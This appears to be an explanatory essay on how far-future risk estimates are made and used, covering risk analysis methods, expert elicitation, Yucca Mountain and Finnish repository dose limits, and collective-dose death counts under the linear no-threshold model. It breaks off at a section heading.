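# Using far-future risk calculations in present decisions: nuclear waste, climate, nuclear war and advanced AI

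## What a far-future risk calculation contains

A far-future risk calculation estimates harm so far ahead that the people deciding now cannot check the estimate against the outcome. Governments and researchers make such estimates for radioactive waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, for the damage that carbon emissions will do in later centuries, for nuclear war and, more recently, for the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction. A regulator may rely on one of these estimates to license a waste repository, and a government may use another to decide how strictly to limit emissions. A weather service can correct its methods because it learns within a day whether its forecast of rain was right, but nobody who licenses a repository will learn what dose of radiation its neighbours receive in the year 100,000. The main question in all these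 cases is what a decision-maker may conclude from an estimate that nobody can check in time.

### Scenarios, probabilities, harm and dates

Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear power plant engineering. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a list in which each line gives a scenario (a course of events that could lead to harm), its probability, and a measure of the damage. For a waste repository, one line might describe a canister that corrodes through, groundwater that carries radioactive material to a well, and a farming family that drinks from the well. Each line covers a category of events, since "pipe break" includes breaks of many sizes, and the categories must not overlap or the analyst will count the same event twice.

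*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a report by the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government, adds time to this list as a fourth question: over what period might these events happen? When a harm is centuries away, its date matters in two ways. The date affects the probabilities, because metal corrodes and societies move, and someone must decide how much a harm at that date counts today. Economists usually give later harms less weight through a yearly discount rate. By contrast, *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste* (Weiss, Larsson and colleagues, 2013) applies one yearly dose criterion "without any weighting of doses in the distant future". It is the guidance on waste repositories from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations many national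 radiation rules follow.

To turn the list into a single figure, an analyst computes its expected value: the sum over all outcomes of each outcome's probability times its value. With dates included, the sum becomes

total = Σ (probability × harm × weight for the date).

An expected value is convenient, but it omits how likely each level of damage is. A yearly chance of one in a million that a million people die has an expected value of one death a year, the same as an activity that reliably kills one person every year. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to treat the two as the same risk. They wanted decision-makers to see a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. A ministry that has to rank forty projects will still want one number for each, and the expected value is a defensible choice. But it loses the most information when a single rare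 and enormous scenario supplies most of the total, as in many far-future calculations.

The list is also never complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 US analysis of nuclear power plant accidents, worried less about the accidents it listed than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the analyst can add an "other" category and estimate its probability from the years of operation without such an accident. They added that the list for any alternative to reactors would also be incomplete, so incompleteness alone cannot favour one choice over another. The second reply is sound only when the alternatives are about equally familiar, because a new technology plausibly has more unlisted risks than an old one. The strength of the first depends on how much experience there is, and nobody has observed a sealed deep repository for high-level waste for even one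 century.

### Measurable risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight raised a well-known objection to putting a probability on a unique future event. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" only for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as when a fire insurer has records of ten thousand houses. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that no such group can exist, such as when an official asks whether anyone will remember a waste site in 3,000 years.

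Kaplan and Garrick instead separated frequency, the result that repeated trials would show, from probability, which they treated as a measure of someone's state of knowledge. If a blindfolded person draws from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, "probability 0.632" means the confidence that person has in drawing 632 or lower. The same person can report the same confidence about a horse race that will run only once. On this view, a shortage of data is the reason to use probabilities. Knight had already conceded part of this point. He wrote that someone who faces a single case expresses an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, then acts on it as on any other probability. Both sides therefore accept that a person can write down a number for a unique event, but they disagree about what the number is worth when it is based only on judgement.

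Knight also noted that a sensible person seldom treats a gamble as wholly isolated, since gains and losses partly cancel over a lifetime of gambles. He made one exception, for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. The exception matters for calculations about human extinction, because extinction would leave no later gambles whose gains could offset the loss.

Separating frequency from probability is useful even to a reader who sides with Knight, because it distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. The first is randomness, which no amount of study removes. Someone who knew that a great flood comes once in a thousand years on average still could not say whether one will come this century. The second is a lack of knowledge, which better evidence might supply, such as not knowing whether the average is once in a hundred years or once in ten thousand. Kaplan and Garrick handled this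 second kind by drawing a family of curves instead of one, so that an analyst can state, for instance, 90% confidence that damage of a given size occurs at no more than a given rate.

They also held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical probabilities. This is little help with decisions that span a century, because the parties seldom share the same evidence or even the same picture of how the world works. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the RAND research institute, called this condition deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the model that connects causes to outcomes, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the results. The RAND study cited the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* as a failure of long-range prediction and the sudden, peaceful end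 of the Cold War as an event that forecasters missed. It proposed asking which present actions would serve long-term interests across many possible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Planners can make such choices without agreed probabilities, as the Thames flood defences illustrate.

### Where the probabilities come from

When there are records, an analyst starts from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the analyst estimates the chance of a sudden turbine shutdown at one power plant from general engineering knowledge, the number of shutdowns at that plant, and the record of plants "deemed to be similar". The analyst has to choose which cases count as similar, and for far-future questions that choice can determine the answer. To estimate the chance that a government will still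 be guarding a waste site in 300 years, one analyst might count all the states that existed in 1700, another only stable democracies, and a third the archives and religious orders that have outlived several states. Each class is reasonable, and each gives a different figure. The National Academies add that past data are valid only if the system that produced them has not changed, a condition that is much harder to meet over long periods.

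Where records are lacking, analysts use a structured procedure called expert elicitation. In the slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineer and policy scholar Granger Morgan defines it as seeking experts' carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as a probability distribution. The organisers define the quantity exactly, choose specialists who cover the range of credible views, train them to answer in percentiles, test the questions beforehand and show the experts the consequences of their answers. They then combine the answers by discussion or by a weighted average.

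Experts tend to be too sure of themselves. In a study by Alpert and Raiffa that the National Academies describe, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value fell outside those ranges 41% of the time, and 23% of the time after a round of feedback. Other errors come from the way people imagine events. People find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. They also give no probability to a path to disaster that nobody can picture. The first of these errors makes estimates too high and the second makes them too low, so simply raising or lowering an expert's estimate will not correct it.

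The best available remedy is to score the experts. In a method developed by Roger Cooke, the organisers include questions whose answers they know or soon will, then give more weight to the experts who did well on them. Some experts end up with a weight of zero. The National Academies report that in most studies this produced better-calibrated results than weighting all experts equally. But good scores on last year's measurements or next month's prices don't guarantee skill at predicting events in the thirtieth century. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to support a predictive judgement from topics on which nobody does. When nobody does, a careful procedure still produces a figure that looks no different from a well-founded one.

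### A small yearly risk over a long time

A simple case shows how far such a figure can move. Suppose that some catastrophe has the same probability, p, in every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the yearly risk p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one event is 9.5% over 100 years and 63% over 1,000 years. Now suppose experts can say only that the yearly risk is between 0.01% and 1%.

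| Yearly risk | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The 100-year figure ranges from 1% to 63%. The spread down each column comes from not knowing the true rate. Even if someone discovered that rate, whether the event happens would still be a matter of chance.

An analyst who wants one number has to average, and the order of the steps matters. If each of the three rates is equally likely to be the true one, the average of the three 1,000-year risks is about 58%. Averaging the rates first, to 0.37% a year, and then compounding gives about 98%. The first method is the right one here because the lowest rate, if true, leaves a 90% chance of getting through the millennium, and using a single average rate leaves out that possibility.

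Waiting does not help much either. The three rates began with a probability of one in three each. After a century without the catastrophe, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, would give about 44% for the lowest rate, 40% for the middle one and 16% for the highest. That would be noticeable evidence against the 1% rate, but it would barely distinguish between the other two, even though one is ten times the other.

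### Forecast, comparison and test

Whether a range like this is useless depends on what a decision-maker uses it for. It can be used to forecast how much harm will occur or how probable it is, or to compare which of two designs or policies leads to less harm. It can also be used to test a project against a limit, where the project may go ahead only if its calculated figure stays below a threshold.

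The ICRP's guidance on repositories treats these uses differently. For testing a design, Weiss and colleagues give a limit on the calculated dose to the public of 0.3 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 when the analyst combines the probability of a scenario with its dose. For the very long term, they recommend using dose and risk figures to compare options. They reject using the figures as forecasts, because estimates beyond several hundred years should not be read as direct measures of health effects. Within a few generations, changes in society, habits and human characteristics break the link between a calculated dose and actual illness. Later, the rock, the engineered barriers and above all the living environment become harder to predict. The calculated figure can then serve only as an indicator, meaning a number used to compare or test designs.

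A risk estimate can be too uncertain to use as a forecast but still good enough for comparing options. In the yearly-risk example, the chance over a century is between 1% and 63%, which is almost useless as a forecast. But suppose a safety measure would halve the yearly risk, whatever that risk is. The 100-year chance would fall from 1% to 0.5% at the lowest rate, from 9.5% to 4.9% at the middle rate, and from 63% to 39% at the highest. The measure reduces the risk in every case, so we don't need the true rate to know that it helps. An error that affects both options equally doesn't change their ranking, but an error that affects only one, such as a wrong corrosion rate for the metal in one of two canister designs, can reverse it.

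The difficulty returns when cost is considered. The same measure removes half a percentage point of risk at the low end and 24 points at the high end, so whether it is worth a billion dollars depends on the unknown rate. Kaplan and Garrick proposed asking what else the money could buy, perhaps a larger reduction of risk through safer cars or cleaner drinking water. That is the right question for a budget, but to answer it an official must compare road deaths, which the police count every year, with an estimate that will never be checked. Comparing a repository with a road-safety programme usually requires a forecast, even though two repository designs can be compared without one.

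The result of a test depends only on whether the estimated risk is above or below a limit. If the rule allows a 10% chance of catastrophe per century, the yearly risk must stay below about 0.105%. A range that ended at 0.05% would pass, wherever in the range the true value lay. The range from 0.01% to 1% includes the limit, so the outcome depends on whether the rule requires the analyst to use the average, the middle, or a cautious value near the top. Which value to require is a policy choice that can matter as much as the limit.

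Kaplan and Garrick objected to limits altogether. They argued that no risk is acceptable on its own, since a rational person takes a risk only in return for a benefit. On this view, even a small risk is unacceptable if a cheap change would reduce it, and a large one may be worth taking if it brings enough in return. The ICRP meets part of this objection by requiring designers to keep looking for better protection even after a design meets the limit. Still, a limit gives regulators a rule that applicants can know in advance and courts can enforce, which an open-ended weighing of costs and benefits does not.

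## Dose limits for nuclear waste a million years ahead: Yucca Mountain and Finland

Spent fuel from nuclear power reactors stays dangerous for far longer than any government has lasted. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., noted that the waste the United States planned to bury included neptunium-237, which has a half-life of over two million years, and iodine-129, which has a half-life of 17 million years. Recorded human history covers about 5,000 years. Scientists considered burying such waste in polar ice or sending it into the sun before settling on sealing it deep in rock, where nobody would have to guard it.

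The United States chose Yucca Mountain, a ridge of rock formed from volcanic ash in the Nevada desert about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, which Congress made the only candidate site in 1987. The design puts up to 70,000 metric tons of waste in tunnels about 300 metres below the surface and the same distance above the water table. Metal cylinders would hold the waste, and shields above them would keep off dripping water. The Department of Energy designs the repository and would run it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation limits, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether the design meets them. To get a licence, the department must show that a person living nearby would not receive more than a set dose in any year, for up to a million years after the repository closes.

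### How analysts calculate the dose

Engineers call the method performance assessment. It uses the same logic as the study of accident sequences in reactors, except that much of the harm comes from slow processes that are certain to happen, such as corrosion.

Analysts start by listing everything that might affect the site. EPA (2008), in its final rule for Yucca Mountain, divides the list into features, such as a layer of rock or a metal canister; events, such as an earthquake; and processes, such as corrosion. Analysts then remove anything with a yearly probability below 1 in 100 million. An event at that cut-off has a 0.01% chance of happening in 10,000 years and a 1% chance in a million years. Analysts may also drop a more likely item if doing so would not noticeably change the calculated dose in the first 10,000 years.

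Screening out processes based on their early effects could have caused a serious error. General corrosion, the slow thinning of metal over its whole surface, does little in the first 10,000 years but continues until the canisters fail. EPA saw that this screening could exclude corrosion, so it explicitly included it in the rule, along with earthquakes, volcanic activity and climate change. Analysts may assume a constant climate after 10,000 years, with rainfall different from today's, because the amount of water flowing through the repository matters most and nobody can determine the timing of the climate cycles.

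Some commenters wanted EPA to lower the probability cut-off to 1 in 10 billion a year, since the rule now covered a hundred times as many years. EPA refused because it thought considering such rare events would be pure speculation. Under its cut-off, any single omitted event has at most a 1% chance of occurring in the whole period. But if several events just below the cut-off are omitted, the chance that at least one occurs could be well above 1%, and the rule sets no limit on that combined chance.

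Next, the analysts estimate when the canisters will fail. They extrapolate from laboratory tests of the metal to hundreds of thousands of years, which EPA admitted is "well in excess of all practical experience". EPA also identified canister failure as the main influence on the size and timing of the peak dose. If all the canisters fail over 50,000 years instead of 500,000, about ten times as many fail in each century, and the groundwater carries correspondingly more radioactive material at any one time. The Energy Department can therefore change the projected peak substantially by choosing another alloy, or by revising its estimate of how fast the alloy corrodes, without learning anything new about the mountain.

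Once a canister is open, water dissolves the waste, up to each substance's solubility limit, and carries it down to the aquifers and then south. Groundwater takes thousands of years to reach the nearest exposed person. That is short compared with a million years, so radioactive material that an earthquake releases in the year 800,000 would still arrive in time to affect the result.

The rule defines a hypothetical "reasonably maximally exposed individual" who lives as the people of the town of Amargosa Valley live today, in a place and manner that put the dose near the top of the local range. Analysts add up the dose this person would receive from water, soil and air. The limit applies to that dose, not to the collective dose, which is the sum over everyone exposed. Nobody expects Amargosa Valley to have the same diet or houses in the year 300,000, or even to exist. By defining the person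 in advance, EPA kept unresolvable arguments about future societies out of the licensing process. The drawback is that the calculated dose is an estimate for someone living as Nevadans do today.

The rule also prescribes a standard case for future drilling, in which a borehole goes through a canister and into the groundwater below. The department has to calculate the resulting dose.

Because many inputs are uncertain, the analysts run the model many times. In each run, a computer draws a value for every uncertain quantity, such as the corrosion rate or the flow of water, from a range the analysts consider plausible, and calculates one possible series of doses over time. The analysts then average the doses across runs for each date, and the regulator compares the highest average with the limit.

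The choice of average can decide whether a repository meets the dose limit. Suppose that at some date 90 runs out of 100 give a dose of 5 millirem a year and the other 10 give 1,000. (The millirem is the American unit of dose, and 100 millirem make one millisievert.) The median, or middle value, is 5, and the mean is 104.5. If the limit is 100, the repository passes only if the rule uses the median. In 2005 EPA proposed using the median for the period after 10,000 years, because a few extreme runs can pull the mean far from most results. Critics replied that the median would discount the scenarios in which people receive high doses. The National Academy of Sciences had also recommended the mean, and the final rule uses it for the whole period.

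The mean can hide high doses when their timing is uncertain. Suppose every run has a bad period of 10,000 years when the dose is 500 millirem a year, and these periods are spread evenly over 200,000 years. On any one date, only one run in twenty is in its bad period, so the mean dose is 25. The repository would easily pass a limit of 100, even though hundreds of generations receive 500 in every run. The mean is a reasonable estimate of the dose to someone living on a particular date, but its peak is low here because the analysts don't know when the bad period will come, and it shouldn't be taken as evidence that the repository is safe.

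### How the limit came to cover a million years

EPA's first general standards for nuclear waste, issued in 1985, covered 10,000 years. In 1992 Congress ordered EPA to set separate standards for Yucca Mountain, "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The academy's committee published its advice in 1995 as *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*. As EPA quotes it, the committee found no scientific basis for limiting the standards to 10,000 years "or any other value", since some important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years. It recommended that regulators judge the repository at the time of greatest risk, provided the geology was still stable then, and estimated that Yucca Mountain's geology would remain stable for about a million years.

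The committee did not say what dose was acceptable, because it regarded that as a question of public policy that science could not answer. It offered EPA a range of existing regulations as a starting point.

EPA's 2001 rule departed from the academy's advice about the time period. It limited the dose to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. The Energy Department had to continue its calculation until the dose peaked and publish the result in an environmental impact statement, but no limit applied to that result. EPA later said uncertainty was its overriding reason for stopping at 10,000 years. Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period and dismissed every other challenge to EPA's rule. The judges found that Congress had bound EPA to the academy's advice and that EPA had not followed it. They did not find that the rule left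 people unsafe.

In the ruling, the judges wrote that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the time of the peak dose and then adjusted it for policy reasons. Some commenters took this to mean that EPA could keep the 10,000-year period if it justified it better. EPA instead extended the period to a million years and added a second, higher limit. EPA's summary *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, which the agency updated in March 2026, still lists the 2008 limits as current.

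| Version | Limit to 10,000 years (millirem a year) | Limit from 10,000 to 1 million years (millirem a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 | none |
| 2005 proposal | 15 | 350 |
| 2008 rule | 15 | 100 |

The million-year limit thus exists because of one phrase in a statute and one committee's judgement about rock. When EPA proposed the limit, Switzerland was the only country it knew of with a numerical standard for so long a period.

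### Why the later limit is looser

EPA calculated the proposed limit of 350 millirem as the difference between its estimates of natural background radiation in Amargosa Valley and in Colorado, where the natural dose is higher. Under that limit, a future resident of the valley would receive no more radiation from nature and the repository combined than people in Colorado already receive from nature alone. EPA dropped both the comparison and the figure after public comment. The comparison was open to dispute because much of the background dose comes from indoor radon, about 90% of the valley's residents lived in mobile homes, and there were several ways to convert radon readings into doses. Many people also rejected the idea that natural radiation shows how much an engineered facility may safely add.

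It replaced them with a limit that many countries had already adopted. The ICRP recommends that members of the public receive no more than 100 millirem a year from man-made sources, excluding medical and some other exposures. By EPA's conversion, 100 millirem a year carries a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about 6 in 100,000. The proportional risk at 15 millirem is a little under 1 in 100,000.

EPA still had to explain why the 15-millirem limit should not apply throughout. It argued that no model could reliably distinguish such small differences in dose so far ahead, and it tested this claim on a simplified model of the site. The analysts assumed just enough broken canisters to produce a mean dose of 15 millirem at 10,000 years, then ran the model to the time of peak dose without letting any more canisters fail. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results grew about a hundredfold.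 The test is good evidence that uncertainty increases with time, and it probably understates the increase, because nobody would know when the remaining canisters in a real repository would fail.

EPA also thought it unrealistic to expect a site that depends on its canisters to perform better after they fail than before. Robert Fri, who had chaired the academy's committee, told the Senate in 2006 that EPA would risk "excessive conservatism" if it applied the 15-millirem limit for a million years and also kept its own way of choosing the exposed person, which was more cautious than the one the academy had preferred. He was speaking for himself, not for the academy.

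Uncertainty alone is a weak reason for a looser limit. The mean dose already reflects uncertainty, because a few runs with very high doses raise it, so a higher limit would allow for the same uncertainty twice. Uncertainty about how dangerous a repository is could just as sensibly justify a stricter limit. EPA made a better argument when it remarked that analysts may add pessimistic assumptions where they lack knowledge. These assumptions accumulate over a million years, and a very strict limit could reject a good site because its analysts had been careful.

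Critics also objected that EPA assigned Yucca Mountain the full 100 millirem it borrowed from the ICRP. That figure covers all man-made sources together, so regulators commonly allow a single facility only part of it. EPA reasoned that the area has no other significant source today. This assumes that nobody will build one in the next million years. EPA defended the assumption as part of its general policy of treating present conditions as permanent, which also fixes the imaginary resident's way of life.

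The two limits also raise a question of fairness between generations. The academy's committee described a principle that risks to future generations should be no greater than people would accept today, and said society could choose this or another version. The ICRP's current guidance on repositories, by Weiss and colleagues, applies one criterion at all dates. EPA accepted an obligation to the distant future but saw no consensus on what it involves or how long it lasts. It added that a dose considered safe for the public now would not harm later generations' quality of life.

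That last point is a fair answer to anyone who fears that the distant future has no protection, but it doesn't explain why someone in the year 9,000 should be protected by a 15-millirem limit and someone in the year 11,000 by a limit of 100. Nothing about the two people justifies the difference, which comes entirely from what analysts can calculate. Raising the limit from 15 to 100 millirem amounts to giving a harm 85% less weight, though this is a mild reduction by the standards of economics. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a harm loses that much weight in about 190 years.

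### Geology that varies within bounds

The academy's committee considered a million-year calculation credible only while the geology is stable. A stable site can still have earthquakes, eruptions and wet periods, as long as it "varies in a boundable manner", meaning within limits that scientists can establish from the geological record. Once the geology has changed beyond those limits, the committee wrote, "little useful information can be developed".

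Yucca Mountain has a long geological record, with ash layers more than ten million years old. The committee was confident that neither the site nor the processes at work there had changed fundamentally in about the last two million years. EPA says the nearest potentially significant fault moves about 0.02 millimetres a year on average. At that rate it would move 20 centimetres in 10,000 years, which would hardly affect a repository, and 20 metres in a million years, which might undermine the model's description of the site.

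Some commenters thought the stable period could last ten million years and wanted the rule to allow for it. EPA replied that the true length is unknowable and that a licensing process needs a fixed end date. Without one, the parties could argue indefinitely over whether the peak dose fell within the period. The choice of exactly one million years is therefore a policy decision, although the geology supports a period of roughly that length.

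The bounds on a risk can also be very wide. Small volcanoes erupted around Yucca Mountain in clusters about one million and four million years ago, and several investigators have used this record to estimate the yearly probability that volcanic activity will disrupt the repository. The estimates EPA reports range from 1 in a million to about 5 in 10 billion, a factor of nearly 2,000. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of at least one disruption within a million years is 63% under the highest estimate and about 0.05% under the lowest. The lowest is also well below the yearly cut-off of 1 in 100 million for leaving an event out of the analysis, so an analyst who believed it could have ignored volcanoes if EPA had not required analysts to include them.

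EPA cited the volcanic record as a sign that scientists can estimate such probabilities reasonably well, which seems optimistic when the estimates are this far apart. The range may still be good enough for testing against a limit, because if the mean dose stays under 100 millirem even with the highest estimated probability, the regulator does not have to decide which investigator is right.

### A dose that does not forecast illness

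The ICRP has warned since at least 2000, in its Publication 81, which EPA quoted, that doses calculated for more than several hundred years ahead do not predict illness. The commission accepted calculations over 1,000 to 10,000 years as one way to evaluate a repository. For later periods, it wanted regulators to make some allowance if the calculated dose exceeded the criterion. It insisted that this allowance only recognized how uncertain the results are and did not reduce the protection of future generations.

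Weiss and colleagues kept to the warning in Publication 122. The ICRP's limit of 0.3 millisieverts a year equals 30 millirem. Yucca Mountain's limit for the first 10,000 years is half that, and its later limit is more than three times as high. The ICRP's alternative limit is a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. By EPA's conversion, someone who actually received 100 millirem a year would face nearly six times that risk.

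EPA agreed with nearly all of this but set a firm limit anyway, because the law required a number that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could enforce. It tried to soften the consequences by requiring the commission to find a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will comply, and to examine the data, assumptions and models behind the projection even when the mean projected dose is far below the limit. EPA also cautioned that although a computer can print a dose to several significant digits, two repositories whose projected doses differ slightly may be equally safe.

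EPA did not fully resolve what it means for a repository to meet the 100-millirem limit. Scientists based the limit partly on evidence about health, but the ICRP holds that a dose calculated for the year 500,000 is not evidence about health. The most defensible interpretation is that if people like us lived beside the repository at that date, they would probably receive a smaller dose than we now allow. A regulator can reasonably require a design to meet that standard, even though nobody will ever confirm the result.

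### Finland: from dose limits to release limits

Finnish regulators limit the dose to people for the first several thousand years. After that, they limit how much radioactive material may escape from the repository into the living environment. Calculating the resulting dose would require assumptions about who lives above the repository, what they eat and where they get their water, and these assumptions fail first. Under a release limit, the applicant has to predict only how metal, clay and rock will behave. Regulators still need assumptions about future people when they choose the limit, but they can make them once, in advance.

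EPA found in 2008 that other countries with dose or risk standards for repositories had typically applied them for 10,000 years or less. Beyond that, regulators either treated the standards more loosely or used other kinds of criteria.

A release limit does not reduce uncertainty about the barriers themselves, and in Finland that uncertainty delayed the licence. Posiva, a company owned by two power producers, has built its repository at Olkiluoto on the west coast. It plans to seal spent fuel in iron and copper canisters, surround them with bentonite clay and leave them 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, and the responsible ministry asked STUK, the Finnish radiation and nuclear safety authority, for an opinion by the end of 2023. Two years after that deadline, the opinion was still not ready. According to STUK's Finnish-language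 press release *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, the main open questions concerned proof of safety over at least tens of thousands of years. Posiva had changed the type of clay in its original plan and still had to show how the new clay would perform.

This was a practical use of a far-future calculation because STUK could withhold its approval until Posiva had justified the change, even though nobody could observe the clay for 50,000 years. In August 2026, STUK announced in *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026) that the facility met the safety requirements, including the long-term ones. By then, STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000.

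The government granted the licence in October 2026, as eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reported on 22 October. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the licence covers 6,500 tonnes of fuel, which will fill about 3,300 canisters, and that disposal should continue until the 2120s. Disposal has not begun. STUK must first inspect the facility, and Posiva has given no starting date.

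Posiva must also send STUK an updated case for long-term safety within ten years, and further safety assessments will follow while the repository operates. These reviews partly make up for the fact that nobody can check the projection against the outcome. Engineers can keep testing the inputs, such as corrosion rates and the flow of water through the rock, for about a century. If an early estimate proves wrong, Posiva can change the canisters it has not yet buried.

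### Yucca Mountain in 2026

The Energy Department applied in June 2008 for permission to build at Yucca Mountain, a few months before EPA's final limits took effect. Federal law still names the site as the national repository. But according to Homeland Security Newswire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*, licensing is suspended, nobody has authorised construction and there is no opening date. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has therefore never ruled on whether the department's projected doses meet the million-year limit.

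The federal government is now considering sites other than Yucca Mountain. Patteson (2026), in *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*, reported in July that more than 95,000 metric tons of waste had accumulated across the country. Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho have signed preliminary agreements with the Energy Department to host sites that could handle every stage of the fuel's life, including final disposal. A department spokesperson quoted in the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’* expected Congress would need to change the clause that makes Yucca Mountain the only permitted site.

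Nevada's two senators want to go further, with a bill that would permanently rule out the site. *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) described the bill as in line with the White House's plan. Senator Jacky Rosen argues that any repository proposal must centre on the consent of the surrounding community. Nevada still opposed the repository after its lawsuit won a limit that covers a million years instead of 10,000. In Finland, Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, counted the stability of Finnish society and the company's technical expertise among the preconditions for its licence.

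## Counting deaths from tiny radiation doses over thousands of years

Yucca Mountain's limits apply to the dose one hypothetical neighbour would receive, so they would be the same whether ten people or ten million lived near the repository. To measure the effect on everyone, radiation specialists use the collective dose, which is the average dose in a group multiplied by the number of people in it. If 1,000 people receive 1 millisievert each, their collective dose is 1 person-sievert. When a dose continues for many years, analysts add up the yearly totals.

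To convert a collective dose into deaths, analysts have to assume how risk depends on dose. Regulators usually use the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk is proportional to dose and even the smallest dose carries some risk. *The Use of Dose Quantities in Radiological Protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) gives the risk of fatal cancer as about 5% per sievert, the ICRP's rounded figure. At that rate, the model predicts 0.05 deaths from a collective dose of 1 person-sievert, whether 1,000 people receive 1 millisievert each or a million people receive 1 microsievert each.

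### From a trivial dose to 5,000 deaths

Suppose that a nuclear plant's releases give each of 10 billion people an extra 0.001 microsieverts a year for 10,000 years. A microsievert is a millionth of a sievert, so the yearly collective dose is 10 person-sieverts and the total is 100,000. The number of predicted deaths is

people × yearly dose × years × risk per sievert = 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ × 0.05 = 5,000.

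Each person's added risk is about 5 in 100 billion a year, or 4 in a billion over an 80-year life. The model predicts one extra death worldwide every two years. About 1.25 trillion people would live during the 10,000 years, and if a fifth of them died of cancer, roughly the American rate, there would be 250 billion other cancer deaths.

If the analyst stops counting after 500 years, the collective dose from the same plant and the same releases falls to 5,000 person-sieverts, and predicted deaths fall to 250.

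The cut-off can change how much a regulator is willing to spend. Zhang (2026) reports that a proposed rule from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example threshold for spending on dose reduction. A sievert is 100 rem, so this is $520,000 per person-sievert, or about $10.4 million per predicted death. At that rate, a filter that prevented the whole release would be worth up to $52 billion if doses are summed over 10,000 years, and up to $2.6 billion if they are summed over 500.

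### Why low-dose risk is hard to measure

Most of the evidence comes from survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The survivors' cancer rates rise roughly in proportion to dose from about 50 to 100 millisieverts up to a few sieverts, according to Harrison and colleagues. The lifetime dose in the example is more than 500,000 times smaller than the bottom of that range.

Studying more people helps only to a limited extent, because the random variation in deaths also grows with the size of the group. In a group of N people of whom 20% normally die of cancer, the number of cancer deaths varies by chance by about 0.4 × √N. For the extra deaths from radiation to be at least twice that variation, the size of the group must grow with the inverse square of the dose, so a dose ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many people.

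| Dose to each person | Predicted extra deaths per million | People needed to detect them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 millisieverts | 5,000 | about 26,000 |
| 10 millisieverts | 500 | about 2.6 million |
| 1 millisievert | 50 | about 260 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on researchers knowing the normal cancer rate exactly. In practice, small differences in smoking or diet could hide the effect or be mistaken for it.

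Several other relationships between dose and risk would fit the data. The risk per unit of dose might be lower at small doses, there might be a threshold below which radiation causes no cancer, or small doses might be beneficial (hormesis). Everyone already receives a few millisieverts a year from natural sources, and any release adds to that. The prediction therefore depends on how steeply risk rises around the natural dose. If there is a threshold above the natural dose, the predicted number of deaths falls from 5,000 to zero, but if the threshold is below the natural dose, the extra dose can still add risk in proportion to its size.

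Critics of the linear model often cite the body's ability to repair DNA. In his blog series *Reconsidering LNT*, Devanney, a committed opponent of the model, also cites two groups whose cancer records he thinks disprove it: workers who painted watch dials with radium, and residents of Taipei apartments built with radioactive steel. In its 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC responds that repair would create a threshold only if it were totally effective at low doses, or if a single track of radiation could do no harm. The proposal also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts.

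*The Public Confidence Game*, a Breakthrough Journal essay that favours looser rules, calls the linear model "both unproven and likely unfalsifiable" at low doses. That is fair as far as direct studies of cancer rates go. But a threshold at very low doses would be just as hard to confirm, so the objection is a reason to be less confident in the estimate of 5,000 deaths, not a reason to predict zero.

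### Radon, carbon-14 and Chernobyl

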